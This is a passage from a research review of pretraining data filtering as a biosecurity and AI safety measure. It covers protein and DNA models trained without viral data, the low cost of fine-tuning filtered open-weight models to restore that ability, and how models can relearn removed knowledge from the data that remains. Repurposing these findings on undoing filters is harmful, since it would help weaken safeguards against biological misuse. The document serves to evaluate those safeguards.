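| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Viruses of eukaryotes other than humans | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Human viruses not on the control lists | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Listed pathogens other than influenza A | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

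The control lists cover pathogens that governments restrict because of their potential for harm. The rise in loss was close to zero on proteins from influenza A, and little more than half the overall average of 0.125 on proteins from the other listed pathogens. Reporting only the average would suggest that the filter had worked about equally well on all viruses, when most of its measured effect was on viruses that these lists don't cover.

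The average also depends on how many proteins of each kind the researchers chose to test. Proteins from human viruses outside the control lists make up 28% of the test set, but proteins from all human viruses make up only 13% of the viral proteins that the filter removed. If each group were weighted by its share of the removed data, the average rise in loss would be at most about 0.07. Neither weighting is wrong, but neither accounts for how dangerous the viruses are.

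Maiwald and colleagues point out that their unfiltered models predicted retroviruses far better than any other family, which may explain the result for retroviruses. At 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's loss was 1.05 on retroviruses and 1.64 on the next-best family. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 35% and 19% for the correct amino acid. At the two largest model sizes, filtering tended to worsen predictions most for the families that the unfiltered model predicted best, presumably because those predictions had more room to get worse.

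A small change for influenza could therefore mean either that the model had little ability with influenza proteins to begin with, or that it learned what it needed from other proteins. In the first case, the result would be reassuring about this model but not about a stronger one, which might learn a lot from the same influenza data. In the second case, the filter doesn't work for influenza. Telling the two apart requires the absolute scores for influenza proteins as well as the difference, and preferably scores from a stronger unfiltered model. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins, so there is a good chance that the first explanation accounts for some of the small changes.

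A claim that filtering removed a particular hazard therefore needs evidence on that hazard. Many viral families may not have enough laboratory data to provide it, as the flavivirus result shows. Even a good result for a viral family would only measure how well a model predicts sequences and mutations, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet translates such scores into a level of biological risk.

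Narrow filters worked quite well on the viruses they targeted. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from human-infecting families raised average viral loss by 0.102, while the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins and raised it by 0.161. The narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed and had little effect on other viral families. This supports proposals to restrict access to data on a few dangerous families, because it suggests that data on the remaining families doesn't easily substitute for what was removed. It also means that excluding other families gives little protection against a family the developer forgot to exclude.

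### What it costs to undo

Further training on the excluded data brought the filtered models' average scores back to the level of their unfiltered counterparts. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for this cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. The further training used less than half a per cent as much compute as pretraining. The cost rose with size, from around $15 at 650 million parameters, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. But the estimate for the largest size is rough, and extrapolating from models this small would be unreliable.

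*Deep Ignorance* gives a comparable figure for its filtered language models, but that figure leaves out the difficulty of assembling suitable text. The omission matters less here because most of the relevant protein data is already public. Once the weights are public too, any protection the filter offers must come mainly from users not knowing how to retrain a model or not bothering to.

"Recovered" again describes an average. After full further training, each model still scored more than 0.05 below its unfiltered counterpart on up to two of 45 sets of experiments on viral mutations, and the largest shortfall was 0.136. Further training might therefore restore more or less performance on a particular virus than the average suggests.

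Some of the lost ability also came back without any viral data. Further training on harmless laboratory results alone raised the average correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214 for the largest model with the widest filter, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered twin's original score. The filter still had an effect, since the unfiltered twin also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

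### Evo 2 and the missing twin

Developers have released at least two well-known biological models with viral data excluded from training. One is Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, trained to predict the next letter in genomes from all domains of life. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes so that the public model wouldn't help anyone design dangerous human viruses.

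Black and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on human-infecting viruses before and after further training on other human-infecting viruses. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Guessing at random among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4. The released model's median was 3.83, hardly better than guessing, and further training lowered it to 3.55. Further training also raised the score from 0.5, which is chance level, to 0.59 on a test of predicting the effects of mutations in a virus that no version had seen. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

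Even this modest gain is uncertain. Black and colleagues also made a control version by further training the model on viruses that infect bacteria, and it reached 3.73. With only 12 test genomes, the difference between 3.73 and 3.55 was not statistically significant. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could process at once, which may have damaged the model and made its abilities look weaker than they are.

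The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have done if its developers had kept the viruses in, a gap that Maiwald and colleagues point out. The perplexity scores from before and after the further training are compatible with very different effects of the exclusion. If a version trained with the viruses would have scored 3.0, the exclusion had a large effect, and the further training reversed about a third of it. If that version would have scored 3.55, the further training reversed all of the effect. If it would have scored 3.8, because these genomes are hard to predict, the exclusion had almost no effect on this measure.

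Evo 2's developers found that the model had higher perplexity on the excluded viruses than on viruses that infect bacteria. But one group may be easier to predict than the other for reasons unrelated to the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary on governing biological AI, states that removing the sequences weakened the model's performance on human viruses. This is probably true, given what happened to the protein models, but measuring the size of the effect would require an otherwise identical model trained with those sequences.

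*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) treats the released Evo 2 as a controlled baseline for judging data filtering. This baseline works for measuring what further training adds, but not what the filter removed. The study also found that the released model's internal representations already carried some useful information about viruses. Here too, a twin model trained with the viral sequences would be needed to show whether the exclusion had removed most information of this kind or very little.

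The effect of filtering is easier to measure for ESM3-open, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, because there was an unfiltered model to compare it with. EvolutionaryScale removed virus-related data from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. Maiwald and colleagues report that the exclusion substantially reduced ESM3-open's ability to predict mutation effects in viral proteins but did little harm to its predictions for other proteins. An average over viral proteins may still hide the same kind of variation as in ESM-2.

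When a model has no twin, comparing it with a related model may not isolate the effect of the missing data. ESM Cambrian is a sister family to ESM3, and its training data includes viruses. But Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* describes it as a model for representing proteins, while ESM3 is mainly for generating them, so any difference in their scores on viral proteins would partly reflect the difference in design. The ESM-2 grid can't replace Evo 2's missing twin either, because its largest model has less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest Evo 2 and was trained on proteins instead of whole genomes.

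## How models learn what was removed from the data that remains

A filter can catch every document on a subject and still leave the model able to work out some of what those documents contained. The protein models trained without viral sequences, for instance, still got better at viral proteins as they got larger. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly with grammar, because software can find nearly every example of a grammatical construction in a body of text, which isn't possible for a subject like virology. Experiments on facts are fewer and harder to interpret.

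### A phrase the model never saw

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", in which the singular article "a" goes with a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained small language models on a collection of about 100 million words. Their search found the construction in 2,448 of the collection's 11.5 million utterances, or 0.02%. They deleted all of these, repeated other text to replace them, and trained new models.

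The test requires a model to prefer a correct phrase to four damaged versions of it, one with the words in the wrong order and three with a word missing. Guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full collection scored about 70%, and models trained without the 2,448 detected examples scored 47%. Removing the examples therefore reduced the score above chance by only about a third.

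Misra and Mahowald then looked for the text that had taught the models the rest. They deleted the construction again, this time along with phrases that resemble it in some way. When they deleted phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", the models gave unseen examples of the construction a probability about 36.5% lower on average. Deleting a much larger random selection of text did less harm. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, even though they look most like the construction and someone designing a filter by eye would probably have started with them.

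Leftover word patterns explain part of the result but not all of it. In the collection, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which favors "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When Misra and Mahowald deleted text until adjectives and numbers were equally common after "a" or "an", the models did much worse on the construction. But simple models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0% on the full test, even when their training text included the construction. This means the larger models had learned more than which words tend to appear next to each other.

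### The sentences that fill the gap

*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a wide range of grammar, using text from Wikipedia. Each filter deleted all sentences of a certain kind, from 0.01% to 18.5% of the total. One filter deleted sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase. The researchers then tested whether a model still preferred "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to the same sentence with "don't". In the example used to introduce the method, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 74.2%, with chance at 50%. The paper describes the effect of filtering as quite low overall.

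Several of these filters deleted a construction only where it occurred with the particular words used in the test, so the models still saw it with other words. Those cases show that a model can extend a familiar pattern to new words, which is a weaker result than learning a pattern with no examples.

Patil and colleagues showed that the remaining text must contain useful evidence, but not which sentences carry it. To find those sentences, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions. For each of 15 constructions, they ranked the training sentences by how much each one supported a model's preference for correct grammar. They set aside every sentence that the filter for that construction would have caught, then deleted the 60,000 highest-ranked of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained.

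Accuracy fell further when Dai and colleagues deleted indirect examples than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 constructions and all five starting points for training, and the median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. For the five constructions that were common enough, they also tried deleting 60,000 direct examples instead, which lowered accuracy less than deleting the indirect ones.

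The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random sentences did, but they met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. One test, for example, requires choosing between "themselves" and "itself" after a long subject with a clause inside it. One sentence that helped, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the right kind of pronoun but no such clause.

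The size of these drops calls for some caution, because the largest were mostly for constructions that the models had barely learned, where removing text may only have shifted their preferences on artificial test sentences. Dai and colleagues also left the direct examples in the data when they removed the indirect ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much would remain if both were removed. Still, the result is a problem for any filter that selects text by what it looks like, because a lot of the text supporting an ability may not resemble that ability.

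### When the remaining text has no clue

Other experiments suggest that models are much less able to use the remaining data to learn what was removed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used larger training runs and found that filtering lowered scores on three of four constructions to chance or below. They ask whether leftover word patterns had raised the earlier scores.

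In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) had already reported a negative result with a different design. They added sentences containing invented words to a small collection of Wikipedia text, rather than deleting text. The training data might include "wug is painting herself" up to 100 times. The researchers then tested whether the model gave a higher probability to "wug has devoted herself" than to "wug has devoted himself".

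Sentences with the same structure as the test but different words helped in only about half of the seven kinds of grammar that Oba and colleagues tried. Sentences that gave the same information through a different structure, such as "wug judges her work", rarely helped. For one kind of grammar, adding more of these sentences made the model worse.

This is consistent with the filtering studies because the two designs test different kinds of knowledge. Whether a wug is female is an arbitrary fact about one word, so a model can learn it only from sentences about wugs. The rule that verbs agree with their subjects shows up in almost every English sentence, so a model that never sees one kind of example can still learn the rule from the others.

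A follow-up test by Oba and colleagues supports this reading. Their original invented words were bare tags with no internal structure. When they used more natural-looking words with ordinary plural endings, models scored 81% to 91% on three kinds of grammar without any added sentences, compared with 47% to 62% for the bare tags. Oba and colleagues think the models mostly recognised the plural "s", a word pattern that remained in the training data.

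### Removing facts

A model can't infer most facts from general patterns in the remaining data. For example, it can't work out that Paris is the capital of France from English grammar or from what capital cities have in common. Removal should therefore work better on facts than on grammar, provided that the filter finds every statement of the fact.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested this without paying for complete training runs. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published both the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The procedure has four steps:

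1. Choose a short stretch of training and find the facts that the model first got right at the end of it and continued to get right at later checkpoints.
2. Search the data from that stretch for documents that mention both halves of a chosen fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and swap them for unrelated documents of the same length.
3. Go back to the checkpoint from the start of the stretch and repeat the training on the edited data, with everything else unchanged.
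4. Test the new model on the chosen facts and compare it with a repeat of the same stretch on the original data.

Nadkarni and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters after replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, repeating each run five times. This changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the data. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. The models stopped learning the facts completely only after a much cruder edit, which replaced every document that mentioned either half of a fact and changed 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

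A model can learn a fact during a stretch of training that contains no document linking its two halves. The model may have nearly learned the fact from data it saw before that stretch, which the edit left in place, and might then need only a little more training of any kind to get it right. Nadkarni and colleagues list this explanation alongside chains of reasoning across several documents, and their experiment can't separate the two. A developer who filters from the beginning removes the earlier documents too, so the leftover accuracy in this experiment probably overstates how much would remain after a real filter.

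They also tried exam questions, which often have no pair of names to search for, so they used search software to pick the 1,000 documents that best matched each question and replaced those. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48% on the chosen questions from a science exam, but only from 90% to 76% on those from the broader MMLU exam. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25% to 27%.

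The difference may be partly due to how well the search worked. Nadkarni and colleagues had another language model read samples of the matched documents. Depending on the exam and the search method, it judged that only 10% to 61% of them contained enough information to answer the question. If the search often picked the wrong documents, it probably also missed some of the right ones. A filter for hazardous text has the same problem, so a model that seems to have inferred the removed information may instead have learned it from documents the filter missed.

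### Removing the names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, edited the data for all of pretraining instead of a short stretch. They used software to replace the names of people, places, organisations and so on with numbered placeholders, but left numbers and dates in. The numbering restarted in every document, so a model could not connect what different documents said about France.

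On LAMA, a test of simple facts, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the original text scored 40.3%, and one trained on the edited text scored 3.8%. Training on the edited text did not reduce general abilities. Models trained on it were slightly better than ordinary ones at answering from a supplied passage, and the 3-billion-parameter one scored 45.5% on a test of common sense, compared with 40.8% for the one trained on the original text. Knowledge of facts about named things therefore seems quite cleanly separable from skill with language.

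The drop to 3.8% is less impressive than it looks because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions. A question about the capital of France became a question about the capital of some numbered place, which no model could answer from memory. The software missed an estimated 10% to 13% of names in the training text, and the model may have learned something from those, but a test without names would hardly detect it. The experiment is better evidence that general skills can survive without facts than that the facts were completely gone.

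### Facts that no document states

Even a filter that removes every document stating a fact can leave documents that together imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on the distances between an unnamed city and well-known cities. Afterwards, the models could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without any of the distances in the prompt. In another test, models fine-tuned only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased.

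This shows that a model can combine hints during training under favorable conditions. The hints were plentiful and consistent, and the models already knew a great deal about Paris. In a filtered collection of web pages, hints about a removed fact would be rarer and mixed with errors and irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. The weaker results in smaller models suggest that stronger models may be better at it.

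Training a model only on text from before a certain year would be a stricter test. The distances identified Paris because the researchers calculated them from the city's location. Ordinary filtered data can contain similar clues, because people who knew the removed science wrote much of what remains, and their knowledge shaped which questions they asked and which results they mentioned. Text from before a discovery has no such clues. A model that still reached the discovery must have worked it out from earlier knowledge, unless a modern preface or a wrongly dated document revealed it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might simply be weak from having much less text to train on.

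### Facts, general skills and assembled skills

A model learns an isolated fact from the documents that state it, so the number that slip through the filter matters a great deal. If $n$ documents state a fact and the filter catches each with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is

$$P = 1 - r^n.$$

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents in its test set. If a filter catches each document independently with probability $r = 0.98$, a fact stated in 10 documents has an 18% chance of surviving somewhere in the data. A fact stated in 1,000 documents is practically certain to survive, with about 20 copies remaining. Real misses aren't independent, because a filter that fails on one forum post will probably fail on similar ones. Still, obscure facts are the best targets for filtering because they have fewer copies to remove.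 Even if one copy survives, it may not be enough for a model to learn the fact, since the effect of one passage faded quickly in Speck and Shepard's experiment.

A model learns general skills, such as grammar or planning an experiment, from thousands of texts that each contribute a little, and the most obvious examples may not be the most important. Removing those examples weakens the skill somewhat, as it did for phrases like "a beautiful five days", but removing the whole skill would require deleting so much ordinary text that the model would become worse at nearly everything.

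Some skills are assembled from parts that are harmless separately. If one essential part is an obscure fact, filtering it out can block the skill, even if the model has learned every other part. But the model can still use that fact if someone supplies it in the prompt. If all the parts appear in ordinary textbooks, a filter can remove only examples of the complete skill, and a capable enough model may put the parts together itself.

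This is a reason to be careful with the finding that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. The experiments behind it mostly measured how well models predict specialist text or biological sequences, which depends on detailed knowledge of the removed material. On tasks that depend on combining pieces of knowledge, the trend could weaken or reverse as models improve. Testing this would require retraining models of several sizes without worked examples of some harmless but complicated task, then asking them to do it.

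Dangerous capabilities combine all of these ingredients in different proportions. Finding and exploiting software flaws seems to be a skill assembled mostly from other skills. A developer could delete every published description of an attack, but the model would still learn programming, networking and debugging from the text that makes it useful. Manipulating people seems even harder to filter out, because novels, advertisements and ordinary conversations all contain examples of persuasion.

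Biological weapons are probably the most promising case for filtering, since building them requires some specialised details that few documents contain. It also requires general laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, which a model can learn from harmless research. Multiple-choice tests like WMDP-Bio focus more on the details than on these skills, which is another reason a filter may lower the score more than it reduces the real ability.

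## Whether small training runs predict the effect on large models

The matched comparisons of language models described so far stop at 6.9 billion parameters, because training a much larger model twice costs too much. Developers face the same problem with every decision about training data, and most of these decisions are unrelated to safety. They usually train small proxy models on each version of the data and assume that the result will carry over to the full-sized model.

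Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that training one 1-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million parameters, if the amount of data grows in proportion to model size. A developer can train small proxy models of the same size on different datasets and choose the dataset whose model scores best. They can also train proxies of several sizes on each dataset, fit a curve to the scores and extend it to the size of the planned model.

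Small proxy runs are fairly good at showing which of two datasets will produce the better large model. They are much worse at predicting how capable that model will be, which is what a safety claim about a filtered model depends on.

### How often small models pick the right dataset

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. They checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss on some test text also gave the largest model a low loss on it. The losses generally agreed closely for models of 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the largest. The smallest models, which used 370 times less, still agreed with the largest on four of the six tests but agreed poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

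Both of those tests consist of questions with short factual answers, whereas the other four mostly measure how well a model continues a text. A test of hazardous knowledge looks more like TriviaQA. The ten datasets also differed a lot, since six of them each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia. A filter usually changes only a few per cent of the data, so its effect may be harder to detect with a small model.

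In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by ten multiple-choice tests. Comparing models of 150 million parameters gave the right answer about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and took roughly 2% of the compute needed for the 1-billion-parameter models. Many of the wrong answers were probably for pairs that were nearly tied.

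Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes. None led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute. This is disappointing, because only a curve can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Such reversals can happen between nearby model sizes. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on how often to repeat scarce data, 35-million-parameter models did better with 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-derived dataset than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 lower.

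Chance variation between training runs makes close decisions even harder. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores from repeat runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests. At 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the 2.9-point drop Anthropic reported for its filter. Anthropic's models and tests were different and may have been less noisy, but reliably detecting an effect of that size would require training each proxy model several times with different random seeds.

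Which dataset looks better in a small run can also depend on the training settings. At many companies, one team compares datasets using proxies with identical settings, and another later tunes the settings for the chosen dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can lead to the wrong choice. They trained 125-million-parameter models on a web dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. Models trained on the original did better at one learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, but those trained on the stricter version did better when the rate was slightly higher.

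Their explanation starts from a single update. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the loss on the test text changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{train}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell_{\text{train}}^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell_{\text{train}},$$

where the gradients $\nabla \ell$ give the direction in which each loss rises fastest and $H$ describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term is large when learning from the training data also helps on the test. The second depends on the curvature and can reverse the order of two datasets. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but quarters the second, so at a very low learning rate the first term decides the ranking.

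Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between results from small models and results from larger, individually tuned ones from below 0.75 to above 0.92. The largest models in their experiments had 1 billion parameters.

The choice of learning rate probably matters most when judging a hazardous-data filter's side effects. Filtered and unfiltered models tend to score almost the same on the retain domain, so a small change in settings could change which one scores higher. The gap on the forget domain is usually larger.

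### A correct ranking can come with a wrong forecast

Small proxy models can rank datasets correctly and still predict the wrong scores. Suppose they predict that a large model will score 30% if trained on filtered data and 40% if trained on unfiltered data, but the actual scores are 60% and 80%. A developer who relied on the 30% would badly underestimate the filtered model, even though the proxies ranked the datasets correctly. Magnusson and colleagues measure how often proxies pick the better dataset separately from the error in the predicted scores.

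The ranking is still useful for choosing between filters or catching one that doesn't work, like the combined filter that Anthropic rejected. But people already expect a model to know less virology after a developer removes the virology papers, and how much it will still know is an open question.

The low learning rate that improves rankings doesn't help with this. A model trained with only tiny updates presumably learns much less than a normally trained one, so its scores are a poor guide to the ability of any model a developer would release.

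Extending a curve from small models can predict a large model's performance. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, a 2026 review of how such experiments go wrong, cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from smaller models that used 1,000 times less compute.

 

Extrapolating from small models takes more care than most researchers give it, though. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. They saw no usable trend when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, curves fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged for larger models, because each curve implied a different level at which the loss would stop falling.

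Models trained on the same data have roughly equal abilities when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size or design. Lourie and colleagues use this regularity to compare model designs, but they point out that it breaks down when the training data changes. Filtering changes the training data, so a developer who predicts a filtered model's loss can't infer its abilities from unfiltered models with the same loss. Two models might predict medical papers equally well even though one has learned more of the style and the other more of the facts. The same caution applies to compute ratios, because they match models by loss.

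### Medicine as a test case

Rathi and Radford tested filtering itself by training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with medicine as the forget domain. They trained one series of models on all the pages, one on only the pages that a classifier had not marked as medical, and two on data in which only the medical tokens were masked or replaced. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

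Medical text appeared in about 77% of documents. The document filter removed 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so it discarded a lot of non-medical text and still left medical sentences scattered through the rest. In tests at 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed medical prediction as much as document filtering did, but harmed biology prediction less.

Rathi and Radford report compute slowdowns for their largest models of about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold when a placeholder replaced the medical tokens. Because compute grows with the square of model size, a 30-fold slowdown means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, far smaller than any in the series.

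Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as in the experiments by Roland and colleagues. The trend follows from the slopes of the curves. If loss on medical text falls with compute as $C^{-a}$ for unfiltered models and more slowly, as $C^{-b}$, for filtered ones, then

$$\text{slowdown} \propto C^{\,1 - b/a}.$$

As long as $b$ is smaller than $a$, the slowdown keeps growing. But as with the protein models, larger filtered models still did better on the forget domain than smaller ones.

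Filtering also had a large effect on written answers at 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford asked the models common health questions and had another language model judge the replies. Models trained with token filtering answered correctly roughly a tenth to a twentieth as often as the matching model trained without filtering. One of them, for example, attributed botulism to bullying and social media. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

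### When small models fail with or without the data

A filter can appear to have no effect on a small model because the model would lack the ability even without the filter. Rathi and Radford encountered this problem with medical exams, and it may also explain why the smaller protein models showed no clear effect on mutation tests.

A developer could wrongly conclude from such a result that the filter isn't worth using, or that the data is harmless because even the unfiltered proxy learned nothing dangerous from it.

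Small training runs can predict large models' results better when researchers measure the probability a model gives the correct answer instead of whether it answers correctly. This probability can rise slightly long before the correct answer becomes the model's first choice. Khaddaj and colleagues found two tests on which small models did no better than guessing, yet the small models' losses still closely tracked those of the largest model across datasets. On two programming tests, Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking datasets by the small models' accuracy was close to guessing, but ranking them by the probability of the correct answer was right about 80% of the time. Using probabilities did not improve the rankings on two mathematics tests.

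### Errors in the labels

How well a filter works depends on the labels that determine what it removes. Rathi and Radford studied this by deliberately making their labels worse. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped more labels at random, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones were removed, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of error.

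Small increases in error made filtering much less effective. Beyond a certain point, further errors mattered less, presumably because the filter already had little effect. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began only after 40% of training.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove anything that looks even slightly medical. This removes nearly all the medical text, but also a lot of other material. Rathi and Radford found that large enough models could still learn the other subjects from what was left, although stricter filters made models of any given size worse at everything.

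Rathi and Radford also found that more accurate classifiers made better filters, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's experience of a classifier that did well in advance tests and then failed. The choice of test documents may explain the difference. Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on the same kind of web pages they used for training, while Anthropic suspected that its machine-written test documents were unlike real training text.

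Randomly flipped labels are probably a poor simulation of the classifier errors that matter most for safety. Random flips leave a small share of every medical topic in the data, but a real classifier's misses tend to cluster, so it could leave nearly all of one topic in the data even if its average error rate is low.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could eventually reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful that a search tool adds to its prompt. They still expect filtering to be useful in that case, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, giving a monitoring system more text in which to spot misuse. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

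### Knowledge that appears abruptly

Experiments on memorising facts suggest how such a reversal could happen. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall details such as birth dates. Models of 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text. Recall began to rise once the share passed 30%.

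The same thing happened when Gu and colleagues kept the share fixed and increased the model's size. Recall stayed near zero up to a certain size, then quickly rose above 60%. Longer training barely helped models below that size. With a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

Loss on the biographies changed abruptly too. Measuring loss instead of accuracy can reveal an ability that is already growing while accuracy is still no better than guessing, but it gives little warning of an ability the model hasn't started to learn.

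Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a consequence of limited capacity. Training favours whatever reduces the total loss most for each unit of capacity $M$. Common patterns in web text come first, but each additional unit spent on them helps less. If loss on web text falls as $M^{-\alpha}$, the benefit of one more unit falls as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The benefit of memorising a fact depends on how often the fact appears. A model therefore learns a fact only if its frequency in the training data exceeds a threshold,

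$$f_{\min} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

Larger models can learn rarer facts. In experiments with biographies of varying frequency, the minimum frequency needed for a model to learn them was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the theory's prediction of 1.28. Several families of public models showed a similar pattern for real facts, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency.

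This gives a rough estimate of how much protection an imperfect filter provides. If a filter removes 98% of the text that states a fact, the fact becomes 50 times rarer. To learn it from what remains, a model would have to be larger by a factor of

$$50^{1/1.15} \approx 30.$$

Suppose a model of 7 billion parameters were just large enough to learn the fact from unfiltered data. A model of about 200 billion could then learn it from the data the filter missed. If the filter caught only 90%, a sevenfold increase in size would be enough.

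Models below the lower size wouldn't know the fact with or without the filter. Between the two sizes, filtering would appear to remove it completely, and above the upper size the filter would again make no difference. Facts in a real subject appear with many frequencies, so the average gap would probably grow and then shrink gradually. A series of proxies that covers only the sizes where the gap grows wouldn't show that it later shrinks.

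The numbers depend on a power law measured mostly with invented biographies and on the assumption that the filter misses documents at random. Gu and colleagues also note that the jumps may be less visible in mixed real-world data, although individual facts should still have thresholds. The estimate is better evidence that an imperfect filter can stop working as models grow than of the exact model size at which it would.

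Gu and colleagues also found that a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only half of the people, without increasing the biographies' total share of the training text, recall measured over the full set rose to 37%, because each remaining biography appeared often enough to cross the threshold. Similarly, a developer who removes some hazardous papers and repeats neighbouring ones to fill the space could make the model better at recalling any hazardous facts in the repeated papers.

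### The distance to a frontier model

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a compute-optimal model with $N$ parameters and $20N$ tokens, the largest model in Rathi and Radford's series took

$$6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2 = 120 \times (1.816 \times 10^9)^2 \approx 4 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. The smallest took about $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ by the same formula. The series therefore covers a range of nearly 900-fold, somewhat more than the two orders of magnitude that the paper mentions.

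The most capable current models are far outside this range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or 1.25 million times the compute of the largest medical model. Newer models may have used more, but not all of them did. According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than $10^{26}$ operations, which is still 250,000 times the compute of the medical model. A reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models may have exceeded this limit.

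The models in *Deep Ignorance* come closer to Grok 4's scale. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Grok 4 took about 22,000 times as many. But *Deep Ignorance* trained models of only one size, so it can't show how the effect of leaving out data changes with scale.

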